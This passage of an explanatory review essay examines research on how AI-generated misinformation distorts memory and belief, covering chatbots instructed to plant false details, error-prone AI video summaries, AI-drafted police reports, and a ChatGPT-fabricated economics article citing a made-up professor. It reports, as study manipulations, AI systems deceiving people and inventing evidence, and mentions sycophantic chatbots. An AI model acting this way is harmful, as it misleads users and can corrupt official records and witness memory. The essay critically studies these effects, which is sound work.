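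This pattern doesn't show how specific the false memories were. The chatbot may have planted particular details, such as the surveillance pretext, or it may have left people so unsure of what they had read that they would have accepted any plausible point about the topic. Lower confidence fits the second possibility at least as well as the first. Shao and colleagues could check this because their test included a wrong answer that nobody had suggested, but every false point in Pataranutaporn's test was one the researchers had chosen as misinformation. A few equally plausible false points that no summary or chatbot mentioned would have shown whether people accepted those too.

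### What made the conversation worse than the summary

The simplest explanation is repetition. A summary mentions each false detail a fixed number of times, but in a live conversation the number depends on what the participant writes and how the chatbot responds. One detail might come up three times and another not at all. The design therefore could not guarantee that the two misleading groups saw the same false details equally often.

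Repetition could matter a great deal. Suppose that each mention of a false detail gives a person a 15% chance of adopting it, independently of earlier mentions. The chance of adopting it after n mentions is then:

1 − (1 − 0.15)^n

If each mention of a false detail had an independent 15% chance of leading someone to adopt it, three mentions would raise the chance to about 39%. A conversation that repeated its false details could thus look more than twice as misleading as a summary even if talking had no effect of its own. Assuming independence probably overstates the effect of repetition, since someone who rejects a detail once will often reject it again, and repetition had only a modest effect on belief in Ye and colleagues' review. The chatbot may also have mentioned fewer of the false details than the summary did, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of each false detail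 in conversation. Researchers could settle this by using the chat records to count the mentions of each detail and check whether people more often adopted the details that had come up in their own conversation.

A discussion may also take longer than reading a summary. The honest chatbot is a useful control here, because people who talked with it also spent time in conversation between the article and the test. If talking for several minutes was enough to muddle people's memories, the honest chatbot should have produced more false answers too. The appropriate measure of what conversation adds is therefore a difference between two differences:

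(misleading chatbot − honest chatbot) − (misleading summary − honest summary)

For example, if 30% of answers were false memories after the misleading chatbot and 15% after the honest one, the false details could account for at most 15 points, whatever the rate in the control group. Hedrih reports that the misleading chatbot group had more false memories than every other group, so time alone probably doesn't explain the result. But extra time spent thinking about the false details could still explain it, and comparison with an honest conversation cannot control for that.

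The chatbot could also tailor its replies to the participant. In the shoplifting example, it connected the false detail to something the person had just mentioned, which made the detail relevant to their own line of thought. A summary has to introduce the same claim at a point that may not interest the reader. Without tailored replies, a chat window may have little effect, since Chan and colleagues found no detectable difference between their scripted chatbot and a written form.

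Participants' own replies may also contribute to false memories. For example, a participant asked about security and privacy might reply that the government should not hide surveillance behind grants for shops, thereby restating the false claim in their own words and arguing from it. Zaragoza's witnesses later remembered some of their own inventions as real, so producing a false detail can create a false memory. However, Pataranutaporn's participants did not have to endorse anything, and some may have disputed the claim or changed the subject. Comparing those who restated a false detail with those who did not would be informative, but it would not settle whether restating the detail caused false memories, because people who already found it believable would be more likely to restate it.

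Conversation may also make people less suspicious. According to the blog post, the researchers suggest that people stay somewhat critical of a static summary but follow the chatbot's reasoning to keep a conversation going. This resembles the philosopher Paul Grice's much older idea that people in a conversation expect each other to try to be truthful.

Psychologists studying human witnesses have compared conversation with written accounts. *Say it to my face* reports an experiment in which younger and older adults watched a video of a simulated crime and later encountered four false details about it, either in a written narrative or in a discussion with someone secretly working for the researchers. *Are co-witnesses special?* notes that some research has suggested that false details from a fellow witness are more influential than those from other sources, but that most of this research compared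 fellow witnesses only with non-social sources such as written text. In two experiments that compared them with an interviewer instead, fellow witnesses had no special influence. The influence may therefore come from encountering the false detail in a social exchange, whoever the other person is. Whether a chatbot counts as a social source is a separate question. Chatbot conversations differ from written narratives in many of the same ways that human conversations do.

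Pataranutaporn and colleagues' design rules out a difference in authorship and partly rules out the effect of time, but it does not separate the effects of repetition, fitted replies, restating and reduced suspicion. A further experiment could separate some of these by pairing each participant in a conversation with a second person who only reads the transcript. Both would see the same false details, in the same words and equally often, so if the participant still adopted more of them, repetition could not be the reason. A third person could read a version without the participant's messages, which would help to show how much the back-and-forth itself contributes.

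### The same false text on a page and in a chat

Two groups of researchers have kept the false content fixed and varied only how they presented it. They measured how credible people found it but did not test memory.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts. Two were true, including one that said vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted urine therapy and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each person saw all four texts in the same format, either as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

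| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format made no detectable difference to ratings of the true texts. But people rated the false texts 0.38 points higher when they appeared as a ChatGPT conversation than as an article (95% interval 0.14 to 0.63), a little under half a standard deviation. They rated the false texts higher still as forum posts. The average rating for the false texts was below the midpoint of the scale in every format, so the ChatGPT format made people less sceptical of the false claims without persuading them on average. People who often used language models and people who rarely did gave similar ratings to the false texts in the ChatGPT format.

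The forum result makes it unlikely that the effect is specific to AI. The conversational layout could explain it, but so could other differences between the formats. The articles had a photograph and sharing buttons, while the forum posts had votes and a username that suggested medical expertise. The experiment also had no neutral format, so it cannot show whether conversation makes false claims more credible or the article layout makes people more critical of them. It used only two false texts, so the result may depend on their particular claims.

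The earlier paper *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. One group read about several general-knowledge topics as static text in an online encyclopedia, another watched a video of a chatbot typing out the same information, and a third heard it from a voice assistant. For half of the topics, the information contained several factual errors or contradicted itself.

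The researchers measured how much more credible people found the accurate information than the inaccurate information. The voice assistant reduced this difference in both experiments, compared with static text. The evidence for the typing chatbot is weaker, since it reduced the difference in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not detectably in the first (p = 0.212), although the abstract reports better detection of errors in static text without separating the two. In the second experiment, half the participants saw the brands ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia and the other half saw unbranded versions, but this made no detectable difference.

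Anderl and colleagues also asked people how easy the information was to follow and how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. The chatbot's text and the static text were about equally easy to follow, so fluency is a poor explanation for any difference between them. People felt more of an intelligent presence with the chatbot. In the first experiment, their ratings averaged 3.72 on a seven-point scale for the chatbot and 2.49 for the encyclopedia. This supports the idea that people apply the habits of human conversation to a chatbot. But they answered these questions after rating all the information, so finding it credible may have influenced how they felt about its source.

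In both studies, participants only watched or read, so they could not ask questions or influence the replies. The results suggest that the look of a conversation can make people somewhat less critical of false content, even when the content is not repeated and the replies are not tailored to them. The effects were modest, and finding a false claim slightly more credible does not necessarily lead people to remember it as part of something they read earlier. A fair comparison with Pataranutaporn's summary condition would require an experiment that combines a live conversation, fixed false content and a memory test, and none seems to have been published.

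### Planted details and ordinary mistakes

As Hedrih points out, all three articles were informational texts that had no particular importance for the participants, and the article was their only source. Someone reading about their own illness or a contract might check a surprising claim against the original. Each article had 12 readers in each condition, too few to tell reliably whether the effect was similar for all three. Five especially believable false details in one article could have produced much of the overall difference.

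The researchers tested memory only once, immediately after the intervention. The effect of the discussion might fade over time, as the chatbot's effect seems to have done in the robbery experiment. It might instead grow, if people forget that a detail came from the chatbot before they forget the detail itself.

The misleading chatbot was instructed to mix false details into the discussion, and the researchers then asked people about those details. Ordinary assistants make mistakes without being told to, so the number of false memories they cause depends on how often they make mistakes as well as how often people adopt the false details. Suppose, for illustration, that people adopt 30% of the false details they meet. A chatbot that plants five in every discussion would leave each person with an average of 1.5 false memories. One that covers 20 points per discussion and gets 2% of them wrong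 would cause about one false memory in every eight discussions.

People may adopt planted errors at a different rate from accidental ones. A hostile chatbot can choose details that fit the article and raise them when they suit the conversation. Accidental errors vary more, and people notice some of them. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study, for example, rejected sounds that GPT-4 had added to a silent video. But users have little reason to suspect a single error from an assistant that has been right about everything else. The researchers used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer model may make different mistakes and present them differently.

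The five questions about false details covered only the planted ones. If the honest chatbot, which was the same model without the instructions to mislead, got something else wrong about the Thai elections and a participant believed it, the test would have missed it. The honest chatbot's results therefore don't show the effect of an ordinary assistant's accidental errors. Measuring that effect would mean first finding such errors in the transcripts of honest conversations and then asking people about them.

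## AI-written summaries and police reports that contain errors

Many people now read AI summaries of things they have seen or heard, such as a meeting they attended. These systems make mistakes even though nobody instructs them to mislead. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, counted the mistakes ChatGPT and Google's Gemini made when summarizing a short video. They then tested whether a wrong detail in a summary changed what people reported seeing.

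### Twenty summaries of a collision

The researchers used two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The only important difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a blog post about the study, explains that ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

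According to *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a Russian news report (Khusainov, 2026), Sim and colleagues listed 19 central details of the event in advance. The summaries left out 51.6% of these details on average, or about ten. Each summary had between seven and 21 errors.

| Type of error | Share of the 20 summaries |
|---|---|
| Left out the collision | 95% |
| Got a central detail wrong | 65% |
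| Got a less important detail wrong | 90% |
| Added something that was not in the video | 60% |

The additions included extra pedestrians and cars, erratic driving, and intentions that nobody could have worked out from the video. One summary said that the pedestrian had shifted position slightly without entering the road.

These figures show what can go wrong, but they are not general error rates. Two models produced all 20 summaries from nearly the same video, so if something about the animation made the collision hard to detect, it could have caused most of the 19 omissions. For example, a system that examines only some of a video's frames can miss a brief event. The required length may also have encouraged padding, since 300 words is a lot for 25 seconds in which little happens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also a small model from 2025, built to be cheap and fast.

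Error rates also depend heavily on the task. Futurism, a technology news site, describes a test by the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann and her colleagues in which most models wrote short summaries of local government meetings with "almost no hallucinations". The models worked from transcripts and minutes, so they did not have to interpret video. The team also found that AI tools did badly at summarising scientific research for reporters. Chin-Yee and a co-author compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals, and describe a subtler error than inventing a fact. A summary can leave out details that limit a study's conclusions, so the results seem to apply more widely than they do, and a reader who has not seen the study has no way to notice.

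### How the researchers made the misleading summaries

Sim and colleagues recruited adults in the United States for the memory experiment through the online platform Prolific. Reported sample sizes differ because they come from different stages of the experiment. It began with 360 people, 331 finished both sessions, and the main analysis included the 328 who also passed the attention checks.

Participants watched one of the two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and took a memory test about the video. The summary named the correct sign for some participants and the wrong one for the rest, who read about a yield sign if they had watched the car approach a stop sign, or the reverse. The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had.

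Every version started from a ChatGPT summary. The researchers chose one of the better summaries, removed sentences about the details that differed between the clips, and inserted passages from other AI-generated summaries. The researchers therefore decided which error the AI-written text would contain.

The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of the errors that the models made on their own. The most common were omissions, which give the reader no false detail to adopt. SmarterArticles overstates the findings when it argues that the first part of the study showed errors "of exactly this kind" to be routine. Many summaries got central details wrong, but leaving out a collision is different from plausibly swapping one road sign for another, because most people who had watched the video would probably notice that the collision was missing.

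An unedited summary might even mislead people less. Someone who reads about cars that were not there, and finds no mention of the accident, has good reason to distrust the rest of the summary, including what it says about the sign. The researchers removed many of these clues by choosing one of the better summaries. Still, the edited text may resemble what a more accurate system produces: a summary that is right about nearly everything but contains one believable mistake. If so, better systems would make fewer errors, but people would be more likely to accept each one. Researchers could find out by giving people unedited summaries from several models and testing them on the errors each summary contained.

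### What 44.8% means when there are two answers

The test had 12 questions with two possible answers each. In one, people chose whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. If the groups had 165 and 163 people, which fits the published percentages, the 95% confidence interval for the 38.8-point difference is about 29 to 48 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each person answered only one question about the false detail, so these figures are percentages of people as well as of answers, unlike those from the robbery experiment.

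Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes the result as nearly halving the accuracy of people's recall. This description doesn't account for guessing. With two answers to choose from, people who had never seen the video would be right about half the time, so a score of 44.8% is about as low as guessing. SmarterArticles calls the score worse than a coin toss, but the score's 95% interval runs from about 37% to 52%, so it may be no worse.

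The same score could result if almost everyone had forgotten the sign and guessed, or if nobody guessed and 45% remembered the sign correctly while 55% confidently remembered the wrong one. A third answer, such as a traffic light, would have helped to distinguish these cases, because people who were guessing would sometimes have chosen it.

Sim and colleagues compared people who read the right sign in a summary with people who read the wrong one. The accurate summary told people the right answer shortly before the test, so the 38.8-point difference combines the harm from the false detail with the help from the true one. The proper control would have been an account that did not mention the detail, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

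A simple model gives a rough idea of how large each part was. Suppose that a share m of people remember the sign and answer from memory, a share s follow the summary, and a share g guess. Suppose also that these shares are the same in both groups. Then:

- m + s + g = 100%
- correct after an accurate summary: m + s + g/2 = 83.6%
- correct after a misleading summary: m + g/2 = 44.8%

Subtracting the third line from the second gives s, which is 38.8%, so about 33% guessed and about 28% answered from memory. If the people who followed the summary had read one that didn't mention the sign, they would have guessed too, and about 64% of the whole group would have been right. On these assumptions, the misleading summary lowered the score by about 19 points and the accurate one raised it by the same amount.

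The model's estimate of 19 points would be too high if people resist false details more readily than they accept true ones, and too low if the false text also weakened some people's memory of the sign. Even so, half of the headline figure is a more reasonable estimate of the harm than all of it.

People averaged 91.4% correct on the other 11 questions. The summary did not mention whether the accident happened by day or by night, and 96.6% got this right. SmarterArticles concludes that people remembered the video but replaced one piece of it with what they had read. However, remembering that a scene took place in daylight does not show that someone remembered the sign. People can easily watch a car hit a pedestrian without noticing which sign stood at the junction, and based on the model above, most probably could not have named it a day later.

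It made sense for these people to follow the summary, because the researchers had presented it as a description of the video by an AI or a professional transcriber, and two days later it might well be more reliable than a vague memory. Some of the wrong answers therefore probably reflect trust in the text, as with the chatbot that claimed to have police records. In Wiechert and colleagues' similar experiment, the effect was smaller but remained when people had a reason to answer from their own memory. Sim and colleagues' effect would probably also shrink but remain under those conditions.

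The timing may have made the effect larger. SmarterArticles describes the original experiments from 1978, in which Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed 1,242 people slides of an accident between a car and a pedestrian. Misleading information misled people more when they received it just before the test than immediately after the slides. Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary a day or two after the video and just before the test. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' misleading summary, which people read soon after the article, had a much weaker effect. The two studies differ in other ways, but forgetting would explain the difference in their results well. If so, a summary of a meeting is safer to read the same afternoon than a week later.

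### Crediting the summary to an AI or a person

Telling people that an AI had written the summary made little difference. According to Khusainov, 46.3% of misled readers answered correctly when they thought an AI had written it, compared with 43.4% when they thought a person had. People who trusted AI more or used chatbots more often were not detectably more susceptible.

Neuroscience News writes that knowing an AI wrote the text gave people "zero cognitive defense". Khusainov warns against drawing that conclusion from a result that is not statistically significant, and the data support the warning. The reported percentages are consistent with 37 correct answers out of 80 with the AI label and 36 out of 83 with the human label. The share of correct answers was therefore 2.9 percentage points higher with the AI label, with a 95% interval from about 12 points lower to 18 points higher.

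The experiment is fairly good evidence that the AI label did not make people ignore the summary completely. If it had, they should have scored about 64%, the model's estimate for people who read nothing about the sign. That is about 21 points higher than with the human label, a difference just outside the interval. But the experiment does not rule out a smaller effect. A label that halved the summary's influence would have raised the score by only about 10 points, well within the interval. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 390 misled readers for each label, nearly five times as many as the researchers had.

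Independent evidence shows that suspicion of AI offers limited protection. In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, a misleading article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers credited it to a human or an AI. In *First Impressions* (2026), people used AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most said they were sceptical of the summaries and ranked them below the reviews, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them as more influential. The summaries also often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. That study concerned decisions rather than memory, but it suggests that an AI label might fail because it can make readers more suspicious of the source without helping them notice which of their beliefs came from it.

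The experiment compared only labels, since ChatGPT wrote the text under both. It cannot show whether people adopt errors more readily from AI text than from text that a person wrote. The human label also named a professional, whose work people might reasonably trust more than a careless bystander's.

### From a recording to a police report

Errors of this kind could do the most harm in police work. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. It influences decisions about pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. Language models can now turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer then fills in a few missing facts, edits the draft and submits it as the official account.

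The Federation of American Scientists, in *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, describes several versions of these products. In some, officers type in the relevant facts or answer questions in a spoken interview. The most ambitious versions draft the report from the camera's recording without the officer's involvement, mostly by transcribing the audio, though some also analyse the video. In all of them, the officer has to review the draft.

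Sim and colleagues' error counts do not transfer directly to products that work from a transcript, because their models had to interpret video. Schellmann's results suggest that current systems invent little when they summarise a clear transcript, but people shouting in a street are harder to transcribe than a council meeting. A transcript also leaves out anything that nobody says aloud. If nobody on the recording says that a car hit someone, the system has no basis for reporting it.

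In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of errors in an AI-generated police report. They gave 432 people an accurate written summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, each participant read either an accurate AI-generated police report of the incident or one that contained false information. The participants then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of what had happened.

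The false information impaired people's memory of the incident and also changed how they perceived it. The experiment did not include a human officer's report with the same errors, so it is not evidence that errors in an AI draft are worse than an officer's own.

The effects were stronger in people who identified strongly with the police. Trust is one likely reason, since these people may be more willing to believe a police report over their own memory. If so, this is a concern because police officers usually check the drafts. But the participants were reading about somebody else's case. An officer who was at the scene saw and heard the incident, which should make at least the more obvious errors easier to spot.

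### Active checking and body-camera footage

Spearing and colleagues found that two safeguards reduced the harm: active error monitoring, in which people looked for errors in the report as they reviewed it, and watching the body-camera footage of the incident. The article's abstract describes the safeguards as "largely effective", while *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on the research, describes them as giving "partial protection". The two descriptions are compatible if the safeguards removed most of the effect but not all of it.

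The study was too small to be sure that little of the effect remained. Each group probably had between about 70 and 110 of the 432 people, depending on how the researchers divided them. A study with groups of that size would usually detect a remaining effect of 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations, but would usually miss an effect half that size. It was also too small to show a modest advantage of one safeguard over the other.

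The benefit of active checking fits Marsh and Fazio's finding that marking errors helped readers of fiction, while a general warning did not. Readers who are looking for errors have to compare each statement with what they know as they read, whereas readers who have only been warned can accept that the text may be unreliable and still read it as usual.

A reader who actively checks a report against memory cannot catch an error in a detail they have forgotten. Spearing and colleagues' participants had read an accurate summary only a day earlier, so they had something to compare the report with. In the model of Sim and colleagues' results, only about 28% of people could have answered the question about the sign from memory. If that estimate is right, even very diligent readers relying on memory would have caught the wrong sign only about a quarter of the time.

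Searching for errors could also lead people to reject true details, as warnings did in some of the experiments that Smołka and Rubínová cite. In a police report, deleting a correct statement can do as much damage as keeping a false one. Researchers who test active checking therefore need to count both the errors people catch and the true details they reject.

The footage doesn't depend on memory in this way, because someone who has forgotten which sign stood at the junction can look again. Spearing and colleagues' participants had only read about the incident, so the footage also gave them much better evidence than they had started with. An officer who had witnessed the recorded incident might gain less from the footage, or might gain more because they would know which moments to look for.

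Footage is an imperfect check because a camera misses whatever happens outside its view, and people may interpret what it does show in light of what they have already read. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, raised this second concern about reports by human officers, years before AI drafts were common. Their participants watched footage of a real arrest, and some also read a falsified report. According to Discover Magazine, the report stated that the arrested man had a knife and had struck the officer, although the footage showed no evidence of either. A viewer who expects a knife may interpret an unclear hand movement as a threat, so it may be better to watch the footage before reading the draft.

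### What a human reviewer can be expected to catch

Companies and police departments often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an AI system's output and corrects its mistakes. Sim and colleagues argue that reviewers can do worse than miss an error, because the error can change what they remember. But nobody asked the participants in their experiment to look for mistakes, and they could not watch the video again. The experiment is therefore a good model of a busy person who reads a summary and moves on, but not of someone who checks it carefully. Spearing and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

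An error that a reviewer misses can also seem better supported later. Suppose an officer reads a draft that names the wrong sign, approves it, and later testifies to the same sign in court. The testimony seems to be separate evidence that the report is correct, even though it came from the report.

Sim and colleagues' figures show that a witness's agreement with a summary they have already read can be weak evidence that the summary is right. After reading the summary, about 84% of people agreed with it about the sign when it was right, and about 55% agreed when it was wrong. Suppose an AI system names the sign correctly in 90% of its summaries. If a witness reads one and then agrees with it, the chance that it is right rises only to about 93%. If the witness answered before reading it and the answer matched, the chance would rise to about 94% by the model's estimate. The difference is small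 because so few people seem to have remembered the sign at all. Reading the summary first would lose more evidence if the witness remembered the detail well.

Omissions are especially hard for reviewers to catch, because checking whether each statement in a draft is true won't reveal a collision that the draft leaves out. They were also the most common mistake in the 20 summaries. A reviewer would find them more easily by first listing what happened and then looking for each item in the draft. Spearing and colleagues tested protection against false information in a report, so their results don't show how well either safeguard works against omissions.

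The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is more pessimistic about police reports. It considers the contamination of officers' memories one of several problems with AI drafts that cannot be solved even in theory. This is true in that an officer cannot unread a draft and no check removes the risk entirely, but the safeguards in Spearing and colleagues' experiment did reduce the harm. The order of the steps should also matter, given how the misinformation effect works, though neither experiment tested this. If officers write down what they remember before seeing the draft, the draft cannot influence that record.

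These precautions all take time. Officers have to watch the footage in full, and an officer who first writes an account from memory has already done much of the work that the AI draft was supposed to save. Departments that adopt the products to save time therefore have a reason to skip the checks or let officers approve drafts after skimming them. An officer who only skims the draft is in much the same position as Sim and colleagues' participants, who read a fluent summary once, a day or two after the event, and had no recording to check it against.

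## A misleading economics article credited to a person or to ChatGPT

Readers of an article about public policy often can't check it against their own memory, as they could a summary of a video they had watched, so their opinion of its author might matter more. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, by Emily Spearing and colleagues (2025), reports two experiments with 1,223 adults in the United States. The researchers varied whether participants thought a person or ChatGPT had written a misleading article, and tested whether warnings or a correction weakened the article's influence.

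### One text with two bylines

The articles argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and people with high incomes eventually benefit everyone. A pilot test had suggested that most people know the idea but have no detailed knowledge of it or firm view on it. For the first experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 to make a one-sided case for it and edited two of the answers into a 529-word article.

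For the second article, the researchers asked ChatGPT to invent evidence. It produced 20 misleading statements, and the researchers built a 366-word article around the seven that a separate group of readers found most persuasive. One statement cited made-up research by a made-up professor, Michael Roberts, that supposedly linked tax incentives for technology start-ups to a 30% rise in innovation and patents.

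In each experiment, one group read that "Alex Kennedy" had written the article, and the other misled groups read that ChatGPT had. The instructions repeated the author's name twice in bold. As with Sim and colleagues' summaries, ChatGPT had drafted the text in both cases, so the experiments compare the effects of the labels, not the effects of AI and human prose.

### Measuring reliance on the article

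After reading the article, people spent a minute on a word puzzle and then rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with seven statements. One statement was that lower taxes for corporations and higher earners "would ultimately benefit all of society". The researchers reversed the scores for two statements worded the opposite way, averaged all seven scores, and called the result "misinformation reliance".

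Researchers ask people to reason from a false claim, not just repeat it, because a claim can influence people's conclusions even when they don't restate it. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, used the same method with invented events. In one article they showed readers, a researcher said that a drug called Cendexyl relieved menopausal symptoms, and the readers later rated whether health insurance should cover it. Readers had no earlier opinion of Cendexyl, whereas many people already have opinions about taxes. A high score in the economics experiments may therefore come from someone who always favoured tax cuts and believed nothing about Professor Roberts.

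Random assignment should spread such people evenly across the groups, so a difference from the control group is still an effect of the article. But that effect includes the influence of any ordinary arguments for the policy, because neither control group read a case for trickle-down economics. In the first experiment, the control group read 378 words about a retiring radio host. In the second, it read only the three neutral statements about economics, 60 words in all, that opened the misleading article.

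Accurate text can change opinions too. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. They had corrected the factual errors by hand, and the messages still moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Spearing's team had no group that read an accurate case for trickle-down economics, so they couldn't measure how much the invented evidence added.

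### Alex Kennedy and ChatGPT

The table shows how many standard deviations each group's reliance score was above the control group's. The figures are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming equal groups of slightly over 100 people.

| What people read | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Article by "Alex Kennedy" | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Article by ChatGPT | 0.64 | 0.85 |
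| Article by ChatGPT, then a disclaimer | 0.58 | – |
| Warning about AI, then article by ChatGPT | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Article by ChatGPT, then a correction | – | 0.48 |
| Warning, article by ChatGPT, correction | – | 0.20 |

The article raised agreement whether it was credited to a person or to ChatGPT, and the difference between the two bylines was not statistically significant in either experiment. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by 2.48 to 1 in the first experiment and 3.10 to 1 in the second. Someone who had thought both hypotheses equally likely would become only 71% sure that the byline made no difference based on the first experiment, or 76% based on the second. By convention, the first factor is only "anecdotal" evidence because it is below 3, and the second is barely above that threshold.

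In both experiments, the article had slightly more influence when people thought ChatGPT had written it. The combined difference was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.39. This is good evidence that the ChatGPT byline did not make readers resist the article, but not that the two bylines had the same effect, because ChatGPT's name may have increased the article's influence.

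A larger experiment by Gallegos and colleagues makes that less likely. They credited the same message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no author. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. Messages with the AI label moved opinions 1.04 points less than those with the human label (95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more), so the AI label could have removed at most about 30% of the average shift. The small differences in the two studies are in opposite directions, perhaps by chance, or perhaps because "Alex Kennedy" had no credentials and the policy expert did. Sim and colleagues also found no detectable difference from labels on video summaries.

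Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label on a chatbot that argued for a policy in conversation with 1,500 British adults. Opinions moved 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, and the researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points. This is stronger statistical evidence than Spearing's Bayes factors. But about 98% of the people who saw no label also knew they were talking to an AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people's beliefs about the author differ.

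### Distrusting AI and still believing the article

Before reading the article, some of Spearing's participants read a warning that AI systems reproduce human biases and can state falsehoods because they can't tell accurate information from inaccurate. The longer version in the second experiment added that AI tools invent statistics, quotations and studies and attribute them to real or fake experts, which is exactly what the article did in the Professor Roberts passage.

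Compared with unwarned people, warned people scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower in both experiments on general trust, measured by eight statements such as "I trust AI-generated content". But their reliance on the article was only 0.07 standard deviations lower in the first experiment and 0.25 lower in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it "can make mistakes" had no measurable effect on trust or reliance when it followed the article, and neither did a passage praising AI.

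A reader can believe that AI-written articles are often wrong and still find nothing wrong with this one. The warning gives them a reason to look for errors, but they also need to know something about taxes and growth to find any. Spearing's team suggested that such warnings might work best for people with moderate knowledge, who could find the flaws but would not otherwise look for them. They also suggested that people may have ignored the warning because they were confident they could spot false information themselves, but the experiments tested neither idea.

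The gap between trust and influence may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose that people who trust AI one standard deviation more than others rely on the article 0.3 standard deviations more. Lowering trust by 0.4 standard deviations would then lower reliance by 0.12, and an experiment with groups of 100 would detect a change that small only about one time in seven. Averaged over the two experiments, the warning lowered reliance by 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from an increase of 0.03 to a reduction of 0.36, which is compatible with a small benefit.

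Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, reported a similar gap among 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and rated it as less objective, but the banner did not reliably reduce their belief that they had been in the right. The contrast is weak, though, because the banner had little effect on either ratings of objectivity or people's belief that they were right. The first fell by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and the second by 0.08, which was not.

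General instruction about AI can also fail to reduce reliance on wrong AI answers when the questions have definite answers. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which high-school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students had first read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. Overall, students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not lower that rate.

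In one experiment in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), a general warning did have an effect. Participants watched a deepfake, a realistic fabricated video, in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5% judged him guilty because of the video, compared with 62.5% of those first told only that deepfakes exist. The warning did not make people more likely to think that this video was fake, and it also made people who watched a genuine video less sure of the official's guilt. It seems to have made people more cautious about video evidence in general, which is a drawback when the evidence is real.

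### Correcting the article

In Spearing's second experiment, some people read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect. It also listed criticisms of trickle-down economics, including that it mostly benefits the wealthy and creates few jobs.

The correction reduced the article's effect from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.48, so more than half remained after people had learned that the article was misleading. Psychologists call it continued influence when false information still affects people's reasoning after a correction. The researchers also used the term for people who had received only the warning or the disclaimer, although nobody had told them that anything in the article was wrong.

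People who received both the warning and the correction scored 0.20 standard deviations above the control group, which was not a statistically significant difference. This evidence is too weak to support the abstract's claim that the combination entirely eliminated the article's influence. The Bayes factor for no remaining effect was only 2.11, and the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.48, which is more than half of the original effect.

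The correction alone reduced reliance significantly and the warning alone did not, but the two groups' scores were not significantly different from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that only corrections work. Together, the warning and correction lowered reliance by 0.65 standard deviations. Spearing's team proposed that the warning became useful once the correction had given people reasons to reject the article, or that the correction worked better on people who already distrusted the source. Adding the two separate effects explains the result just as well, since the warning alone lowered reliance by 0.25 standard deviations and the correction alone by 0.37, for a total of 0.62.

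The correction has the same weakness as the reliance score. Its criticisms were arguments against the policy, which may themselves have lowered people's agreement with tax cuts. If so, the combined group ended up near the control group partly because the arguments for and against tax cuts offset each other, and some of its members may still have believed in Professor Roberts. Measuring this effect would require a group that read the criticisms without the misleading article.

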